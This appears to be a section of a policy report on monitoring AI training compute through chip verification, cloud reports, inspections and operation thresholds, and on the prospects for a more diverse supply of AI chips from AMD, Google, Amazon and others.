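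Verifying a chip's firmware version does not show whether the chip is training a model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run to check whether they produced the same weights. The scheme also relies on supply-chain tracking, so that nobody can train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

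The inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. Suppose a secret run uses 10,000 of a million chips, or 1 per cent. A sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 10,000, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. But if 40 per cent of the fleet were in-house chips that couldn't save fingerprints, the developer could do the secret run on those, and sampling the other 60 per cent would never reveal it.

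Repeating part of a training run also depends on the chip. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two designs that add the same numbers in different orders get slightly different results. These differences can grow over many training steps. The inspectors would therefore do best to use a small, secure cluster of the same chips the developer used. They could buy Nvidia's GPUs, but would have to ask Google for TPUs.

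A more direct approach would be to build an operation counter into each chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 monitoring and enforcement tools and finds that this one still needs research. RAND researchers noted that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find software faults, and Ansari considers them the option most vulnerable to tampering. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not the main problem.

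Time is a bigger problem. Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, then another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Every company that designs its own AI chips would have to do the same work, and a developer could avoid the controls by using whichever chip got them last.

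A separate device could reduce this dependence on each designer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an "interlock" that checks a chip's activity without relying on the chip's internal workings. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends an open-source security processor for this and suggests the number of training operations as one of the first claims to verify. The processor could build on Caliptra, an open-source security design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly started, so several chip makers already have some experience with a shared component.

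The same security processor could work with many chips, but the rest of the device would need more adaptation. It would have to keep up with Trainium3's fast links and read Ethernet traffic on OpenAI's Jalapeño. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved problem for any such device: how to confirm from the data passing between chips that a cluster ran only the declared workload. Each chip has its own kernels and communication patterns, so a solution for Nvidia's GPUs might not work on a TPU.

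### Cloud reports and inspections

Cloud providers already record much of what a regulator needs, including chip type, hours of use, network layout and power draw, because they use this information to bill customers. Ansari rates using these records for monitoring as ready now, and the US has tried a version of it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report them, and directed the government to prepare rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

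In-house chips improve these records in one way, because a cloud provider that designed a chip usually understands the chip's performance data best. But when Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, there is no outside customer to identify and perhaps no bill. A reporting rule would have to cover a company's internal use as well as rentals, or it would miss some of the largest training runs.

A regulator would also have to combine reports from different cloud providers, since a developer such as Anthropic rents from several. It could ask each provider to report when a customer passes a set number of chip-hours, which would not require access to the customer's data or code. But if the limit were a million chip-hours at each provider, a customer could use 900,000 at each of three without being reported. To prevent this, providers would have to share their totals and convert hours on different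 chips into a common unit.

Software classifiers can also use power use and network traffic to estimate whether a job is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time, but nobody had systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work. Even without disguise, many alarms would be false. Suppose 50 of a cloud's 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for both kinds of job. It would flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs, so half its alarms would be wrong. Reinforcement learning makes classification harder because much of the run looks like ordinary inference. A classifier would probably also need retraining for each kind of chip, since each has its own pattern of power use.

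An inspector on site can count TPU racks as easily as GPU racks, compare them with the registry and read the power meter. To learn what the racks have been used for, the inspector needs access to the developer's logs and staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun working with some. These evaluators could compare a training log with the company's internal chip schedule, whichever chips it used. But so far Anthropic invites them voluntarily and could withdraw the invitation.

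Staff can also report violations that no instrument detects. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. A secret training run at a large company would probably involve many people, any of whom could report it. But a government could still choose a small, loyal team or threaten those who talk.

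### Counting training operations

Some laws decide which AI models to regulate by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ansari notes that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

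A developer can estimate the number from the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two to process the token and about four to work out how the weights should change. A model with 55 billion active weights, as many as Amazon's Ergo, would therefore need 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on an assumed 30 trillion tokens, just below the EU's threshold. This formula does not depend on the chip, but an inspector needs the developer's training records to use it.

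An inspector without those records can estimate the number from the hardware:

training operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The result of this calculation varies greatly with the chip and number format. The table shows how many chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The last column shows how many would have made a cluster reportable under Biden's order, which set the threshold at a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second for clusters with fast networks.

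| Chip and number format | Peak speed, quadrillion operations a second | Chips for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | Chips for a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, sixteen-bit | 0.99 | about 32,500 | about 101,000 |
| Trainium3, eight-bit | 2.5 | about 12,900 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, eight-bit | 5 | about 6,400 | 20,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, four-bit | 15 | about 2,100 | about 6,700 |

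The legal thresholds count a four-bit operation the same as a sixteen-bit one, although four-bit numbers are much less precise. A Blackwell Ultra at four bits therefore counts 15 times as much as an H100 at sixteen. If the laws multiplied operations by bit length, as the US export rules do, the ratio would be 3.8. Most training runs also mix formats, so an inspector would need to know how much of the work used each one.

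Utilisation adds more uncertainty. An inspector who assumed 40 per cent for a system that achieved 60 per cent would undercount the operations by a third. A meter in the chip would remove this error but could also count repeated calculations. Chips that are short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them, which can raise the number of operations by up to a third without any extra training. The law would have to state whether those operations count, and every chip's meter would have to follow the same rule.

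Even an exact count of training operations becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, and would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

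Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that this is already a problem for the higher threshold. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some of the year's leading models may therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Many could still be above the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as high.

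IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that regulators should consider a model's actual abilities and how much AI speeds up research. A lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes the recommendation more credible. But it would also cover weaker models from less efficient developers, and algorithmic progress would eventually make the threshold too high again.

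The LessWrong post calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. That is true of agreements that cover only the very largest clusters. The runs in the table still take thousands of chips for months, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues designed their tools to detect. But 12,900 Trainium3 chips would be only 1.3 per cent of a fleet of a million, and 2,100 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would draw about 4 megawatts at an assumed 2 kilowatts each, no more than many ordinary data centres. Satellite images and electricity bills would not reveal such a run at a large company. Inspectors would have to examine how the company used its known chips, and this part of monitoring depends most on the chip's design.

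### Which tools need a common supplier?

| What the tool needs | Tools |
|---|---|
| A common supplier | A registry built from sales records or factory records; operation meters inside chips, unless every designer adds its own |
| Common standards | Location verification; attestation; cloud reports in a shared unit; thresholds with a shared counting rule |
| Nothing from the chip | Counting racks on site; checking customers' identities; embedded evaluators; whistleblower programmes |

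A factory registry relies on TSMC and the memory makers as common suppliers, not on Nvidia, so it would cover in-house chips even if Nvidia lost most of its market. It would stop working well only if manufacturing spread to many more companies, or to factories in countries that refused to share their records.

Even with common standards, laboratories would have a lot of chip designs to review. If Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI each released one design a year and Meta released two, there would be eight to examine. A government that already tests other security equipment could manage this, especially if several designs share a security processor. The companies would probably resist showing outsiders how their newest chips work, but a government could require a review before a chip is exported or used in public contracts.

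An agreement between the US and China would be much harder to monitor. Each side's inspectors would want to examine the other's chip designs themselves, because they would not trust an American laboratory's review of the TPU or a Chinese review of Huawei's Ascend. But those designs are both trade secrets and military concerns. Methods that reveal little about a chip's design are therefore more promising than security features that one side's companies put inside the chip. These methods include counting racks, interviewing staff and attaching devices that both sides have built and checked.

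## How feasible is a more diverse supply of AI chips?

Large buyers can already choose among several chip designs. By late 2026 AMD was shipping complete racks to compete with Nvidia's, Google was selling TPUs for use in other companies' data centres, and Amazon planned to sell Trainium the same way in 2027. Having a choice gives buyers some protection from Nvidia's prices and policies, but not from a production stoppage in Taiwan, because TSMC makes nearly all of these chips.

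### Four kinds of diversity

A more diverse supply can mean more designers, manufacturers, owners or countries. Increasing one often doesn't increase the others. If Meta buys TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia's share falls, but TSMC makes the chips either way and Meta was already one of the five largest owners. TSMC's Arizona plant, which began making Blackwell processors in October 2025, adds a country without adding a manufacturer. A new cloud company in the Gulf that buys Nvidia's GPUs adds an owner and a country but increases Nvidia's share.

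| Proposal | More designers? | More manufacturers? | More owners? | More countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AMD's GPUs instead of Nvidia's | Yes, in effect | No | No | No |
| Sell TPUs and Trainium to outside data centres | Yes, for buyers | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Portable software and open links | Yes, indirectly | No | No | No |
| National computing programmes | Only if they avoid Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
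| European and Indian chip designs | Yes | No, if TSMC makes them | No | Yes, for design |
| Competition remedies | Yes, indirectly | No | Possibly | No |
| Orders for Intel's and Samsung's factories | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last proposal adds manufacturers, and the industry has done the least of it.

### AMD as a second source

AMD's MI355X, the counterpart of Nvidia's Blackwell, has good hardware and uneven software. In February, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found it competitive with Nvidia's B200 per dollar when it used only some of the standard methods for speeding up inference. Leading AI companies combine three of these methods: four-bit numbers, separate groups of chips for processing prompts and generating replies, and a model's experts spread over many chips. AMD's software handled each reasonably well alone but poorly in combination. The software was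 improving fast, however, and AMD almost doubled the chip's throughput on DeepSeek R1 in under two months.

In August the results still depended heavily on the model and the software. Nvidia led by up to fivefold on GLM-5.3. Quilici and colleagues judged that AMD's chips would have lost there even if they had been free, because hosting and power make up roughly a fifth of total cost. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's chips did much better with AMD's own serving software, beating Nvidia's GB300 per dollar over part of the range.

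Results from MLPerf, the industry benchmark, need similar care. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs came first on DeepSeek R1 in September. Nvidia had tested its GB200 and GB300 in groups of 288, so AMD's cluster could have come first even if each Nvidia GPU were 1.7 times as fast. For training, Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026), which is Nvidia's own account, reports that only Nvidia submitted results for every test in November's round. A company choosing chips for training therefore has less public evidence about the alternatives.

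AMD's competitor to Vera Rubin is Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs. AMD (2026) lists a four-bit peak of up to 2.9 quintillion operations a second and up to 31 terabytes of memory. Each GPU therefore has a peak of about 40 quadrillion operations a second and 430 gigabytes of memory, respectively 15 and 50 per cent more than a Rubin GPU. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts the price at \$5 million to \$5.5 million a rack, or \$69,000 to \$76,000 per GPU. According to Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026), AMD claims 30 per cent more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, but some of the main networking figures come from simulations. AMD (2026) also says in its footnotes that it modelled the throughput per GPU.

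AMD's Helios racks arrived roughly on time, at least in small numbers. Early in the year SemiAnalysis predicted that manufacturing problems would delay mass production until the second quarter of 2027, and an AMD vice president replied that the company was "on target for 2H 2026", Tom's Hardware reported. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD began volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running by November. AMD did not say how many racks it had shipped, so SemiAnalysis may still be right about mass production.

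AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027. That would make AMD a serious second source, but it is less than the capacity planned for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will fill with Nvidia's systems. AMD's data-centre revenue was \$8.5 billion in the third quarter, about 8 per cent of Nvidia's, and that figure includes large sales of ordinary server processors.

The terms of OpenAI's deal with AMD are also unusual. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations. In return, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. Shan and colleagues estimate that this amounts to a rebate of up to 105 per cent of the chips' price. AMD cannot offer every customer such terms, and the order is weaker evidence of the chips' quality than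 a full-price purchase would be.

### TPUs and Trainium outside their owners' clouds

For a decade, companies that wanted TPUs had to rent them from Google. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes the first sales to outside customers. In July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that the chips were becoming a commercial hardware business, although Google still kept most of them. Google also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to the Korean news report *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). The report cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of \$84 billion in direct sales in 2027 and \$108 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure is about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its October 2026 rate.

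*Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google has approached cloud providers that Nvidia has financed. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Oracle, one of Nvidia's largest customers, became the first major cloud outside Google to offer TPUs in October. This matters more to small developers than the direct sales do, because they can now leave Google without rewriting their TPU code for another chip, if Oracle has capacity. OpenAI said the same week that it also planned to buy TPUs.

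Amazon is about a year and a half behind. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that Amazon will ship complete Trainium systems to customers' data centres from late 2027. The article cites SemiAnalysis' estimate of \$20,000 to \$25,000 for a Trainium3 chip, against about \$53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. Amazon had not announced prices, customers or specifications by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026).

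| Route | What the buyer gets | Price | Expected volume | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Helios | Racks of 72 GPUs | \$5 million to \$5.5 million a rack | About 3 gigawatts in 2027 | Since the third quarter of 2026 |
| Google TPU | Chips for its own data centre, or rental from Google or Oracle | Not public for direct sales | \$84 billion in 2027 (Morgan Stanley forecast) | Since 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Complete systems | Not announced | Not announced | Late 2027 |

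By late 2027, Trainium3 will be two years old, so Amazon may sell Trainium4 to outside buyers instead. Because Amazon built Trainium for its own racks, cooling and networks, its engineers are now testing it in buildings Amazon did not design and with other companies' networking equipment.

Amazon's chip unit has had separate accounts from the company's cloud business since December 2025, Xie and colleagues note, so the unit has reason to sell chips to the cloud's competitors. But Peter DeSantis, who runs the unit, expects supply from TSMC to be the main difficulty. While that supply is short, each chip that Amazon sells is one that its cloud cannot rent out, so outside sales would change who owns the computing power without adding to it.

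### What a second kind of chip costs

A company that switches to a different AI chip first has to port its code. Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, began moving a model to Amazon's Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from several Amazon employees and a group of AI agents, according to TechSpot. Engineers also have to learn new tools and retune the kernels for speed, and they have to retune them again for new models and new generations of the chip. Le Fil IA's *Amazon prépare, selon Bloomberg, la vente de ses puces Trainium* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed dozens of engineers to run more than a million Trainium chips.

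Splitting a fleet between two kinds of chip adds overhead, as well as the risk that one part sits idle. The company has to test every model on both kinds, keep spare capacity in both and decide where to send each request. A coding session that starts on one kind can't easily move to the other, because the stored record of the conversation is in the wrong format and the second chip would have to process the whole prompt again.

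Most of these costs grow slowly with the size of the fleet. Suppose an engineer costs \$500,000 a year and Anthropic employs 50 for Trainium, for a total of \$25 million. If a million chips cost \$1 an hour each, the fleet costs \$8.8 billion a year, and the engineers add 0.3 per cent. A company with 250 GB300s pays about \$5 million a year for them. Moving to Trainium3 at half the cost per token would save it \$2.5 million a year, the cost of five engineers. A more diverse choice of chips therefore mainly helps the largest buyers, unless software lowers the cost of switching.

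Amazon is trying to lower it with the PyTorch software described earlier, and has agreed to pay \$7.5 billion for most of the technology and staff of Decart AI, which makes tools for moving software between chips. Reactor's founders were impressed by how fast Trainium's software was improving, but the company still did most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

### Portable software and open links

PyTorch, Triton, vLLM and OpenXLA are the four open-source projects that do most to make AI software portable between chips, and each works at a different layer. OpenXLA grew out of Google's compiler for TPUs and translates whole models for different chips.

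These projects get a model to run, but a portable program is often slow on the less popular chip. A method called context parallelism divides one long conversation among several chips. In August vLLM supported it on Nvidia's GPUs, but its list of supported hardware marked it as unsupported for every AMD option. Quilici and colleagues count this method as part of CUDA's advantage. AMD also put many of its best improvements into its own serving program instead of vLLM.

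Portable software can also contain errors that are easy to miss. SGLang can read prompts on one group of GPUs and write replies on another, and the two groups may divide the model differently. In a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the system found only 2 of 128 hidden facts because it had copied parts of the conversation record to the wrong places. After a correction, it found all 128. A speed test would not have revealed the fault. A company that mixed two makers' chips in one service would have to get more of these transfers right.

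Open link standards could, in principle, let a chip designer buy switches from several suppliers instead of developing its own network, as Amazon had to do. UALink is an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink for the fast connections within a scale-up domain, and Ultra Ethernet adapts ordinary Ethernet for AI traffic between racks. The groups behind the two standards published their first full specifications in 2025.

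The UALink switches came late. Tom's Hardware noted at the start of 2026 that UALink's adoption would depend on small companies such as Astera Labs, Auradine, Enfabrica and Xconn. Nvidia had already hired Enfabrica's chief executive and licensed the company's technology. The first Helios racks send UALink messages over Ethernet instead. Shilov (2026) warns in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that this could reduce performance. A common link also doesn't make different chips interchangeable. A GPU and a TPU on the same switch would still need different kernels and would finish their shares of the work at different times.

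### Anthropic's mixed fleet

Anthropic has gone furthest in using several kinds of chip. It runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and was among the first Helios customers. The main benefit is supply, since Anthropic could not have obtained a million TPUs' worth of computing power from Nvidia alone at short notice. Another benefit is resilience to outages. When a failure at Amazon's cloud disrupted services around the world in October 2025, CNBC reported that Claude stayed available because Anthropic also used other clouds. Several clouds using the same GPU would have given the same protection, because it came from having more than one cloud owner.

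The faults are well documented too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers for several weeks. One bug sent requests to servers set up for longer prompts and was unrelated to the type of chip. The other two involved TPUs. A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler fault sometimes removed the best next word.

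The compiler fault shows why a model can behave differently on different chips. Claude calculated the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor for this step works in 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler converted some operations and not others. Two steps that should have identified the same token as the most likely sometimes identified different ones, and the chip dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had used a workaround since December 2024. When its engineers replaced the workaround in August, they exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate search for the most likely tokens. They switched to an exact search, which was slightly slower. Symptoms varied between platforms, which made the causes harder to find.

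These bugs affected a minority of requests, and Anthropic has since bought far more TPUs, so it evidently thinks the benefits outweigh such problems. But its fleet may become less balanced. Parekh reports that about \$400 billion of the commitments in Anthropic's securities filing relate to TPUs. Anthropic could end up as dependent on Google as other developers are on Nvidia.

### Governments as buyers

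Governments can choose to buy from a second supplier, as the US Department of Energy has done for years. It required two of its main computing centres to buy machines with different architectures. Of its first three exascale supercomputers (machines that perform a quintillion high-precision operations a second), two use AMD's chips, one uses Intel's and none uses Nvidia's. These orders helped AMD develop data-centre GPUs before many AI companies wanted them. For AI, the department has bought from both AMD and Nvidia, with AMD supplying two systems at Oak Ridge and Nvidia supplying 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for one machine at Argonne.

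Europe's public supercomputers rely more on Nvidia. The four largest that the EU's joint supercomputing programme had helped fund by 2025 contain about 54,000 accelerators. Nvidia made those in JUPITER in Germany, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, and AMD made those in LUMI in Finland. Nvidia's share is 78 per cent by number and about 88 per cent by peak sixteen-bit speed. AMD's share will rise somewhat with the exascale machine it is building in France with Eviden, a French company. India's national AI programme subsidises rentals from private clouds, and Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up about three-quarters of the roughly 18,700 accelerators in its first round. These programmes spread accelerators across more owners and countries, but Nvidia is about as dominant in them as in the commercial market, or more so.

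Domestic designs are at an early stage. Europe's best-known effort, SiPearl's Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor that TSMC makes. A European project called DARE includes an inference chip, but its €240 million budget is about a quarter of the \$1 billion assumed earlier for a single competitive design. India wants its own GPU by about 2030. Tata is building a large factory in Gujarat, but it will use processes of 28 nanometres and older, several generations behind what a leading accelerator needs.

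A purchase guarantee would probably help a new designer more than a research grant. In 2025 the European Commission proposed four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. If it reserved a fifth of those 400,000 chips for suppliers other than Nvidia, they would sell 80,000. In the earlier example, an in-house chip with 80 per cent of a GPU's output needed a run of 59,000 to break even. The rule would have to favour one design, because four suppliers with 20,000 chips each would all fall short of that number. Unless the rule also required a European design, AMD or Google would probably win the order.

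A competition authority could remove some obstacles without spending anything. It could forbid contracts that keep other chips out of a data centre, or require Nvidia to sell its GPUs without its switches. It could also strike the term in the CUDA licence that bars customers from reverse-engineering compiled programs to translate them for other companies' chips. These remedies would help rivals that already have good chips and enough supply, but they would not give anyone more capacity at TSMC.

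### Resilience against control

The benefit of having more chip designers depends on what goes wrong. If Nvidia supplied 60 per cent of the world's new computing power and a design fault stopped its shipments, buyers would lose that 60 per cent. If four designers had equal shares, a fault at one would remove 25 per cent, and buyers could shift some orders to the other three. More designers also limit how far any one can raise prices or refuse customers. But if TSMC stopped production, buyers would lose roughly 90 per cent, whether Nvidia had its 60 per cent share or four designers had equal shares.

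New owners of AI chips reduce a regulator's control more than new designers do. Suppose a regulator supervises one designer and 20 large owners, or 21 companies. With five designers, it would supervise 25. If the number of owners then doubled, it would supervise 45, and the new owners would be especially hard to supervise if they were small or in countries that don't cooperate.

Outside sales of TPUs and Trainium do both at once. Once Google has sold the chips, it also can no longer cut off the customer. ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report on Amazon's sales talks in June, says that DeSantis cited growing demand outside the US for locally controlled computing. The independence these buyers want would make them harder for the US to supervise, though they would still need American permission to import the chips.

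Defenders of diversity can reply that having more designers does little to weaken control while they all use the same factories. The evidence so far supports this for new chips. AMD's MI455X competes with Nvidia's GPUs, but *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) describes it as using TSMC's CoWoS packaging, as Nvidia's GPUs do. The factory registry described earlier could cover almost every leading accelerator outside China, and a government that could stop deliveries from TSMC or the memory makers could stop any designer.

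The reply is much weaker once chips leave the factory. TSMC's records show who designed a chip but not who ends up owning it, and stopping production doesn't affect the millions of chips already installed. A government also can't stop production to act against one data centre operator that breaks the rules without cutting off the same designer's other customers.

Shared reliance on TSMC is also the largest single risk to supply. If a policy kept all production there for the sake of control, buyers would remain exposed to a failure at TSMC, however many companies designed chips. Moving a third of production to Intel and Samsung would reduce that exposure and give a regulator three foundries to deal with instead of one. All three buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML, so some control would remain further up the supply chain. A regulator would lose far less control this way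 than by adding hundreds of new owners, but this is also the slowest kind of diversity to achieve, because Intel and Samsung would first have to win designers' trust and build enough capacity.
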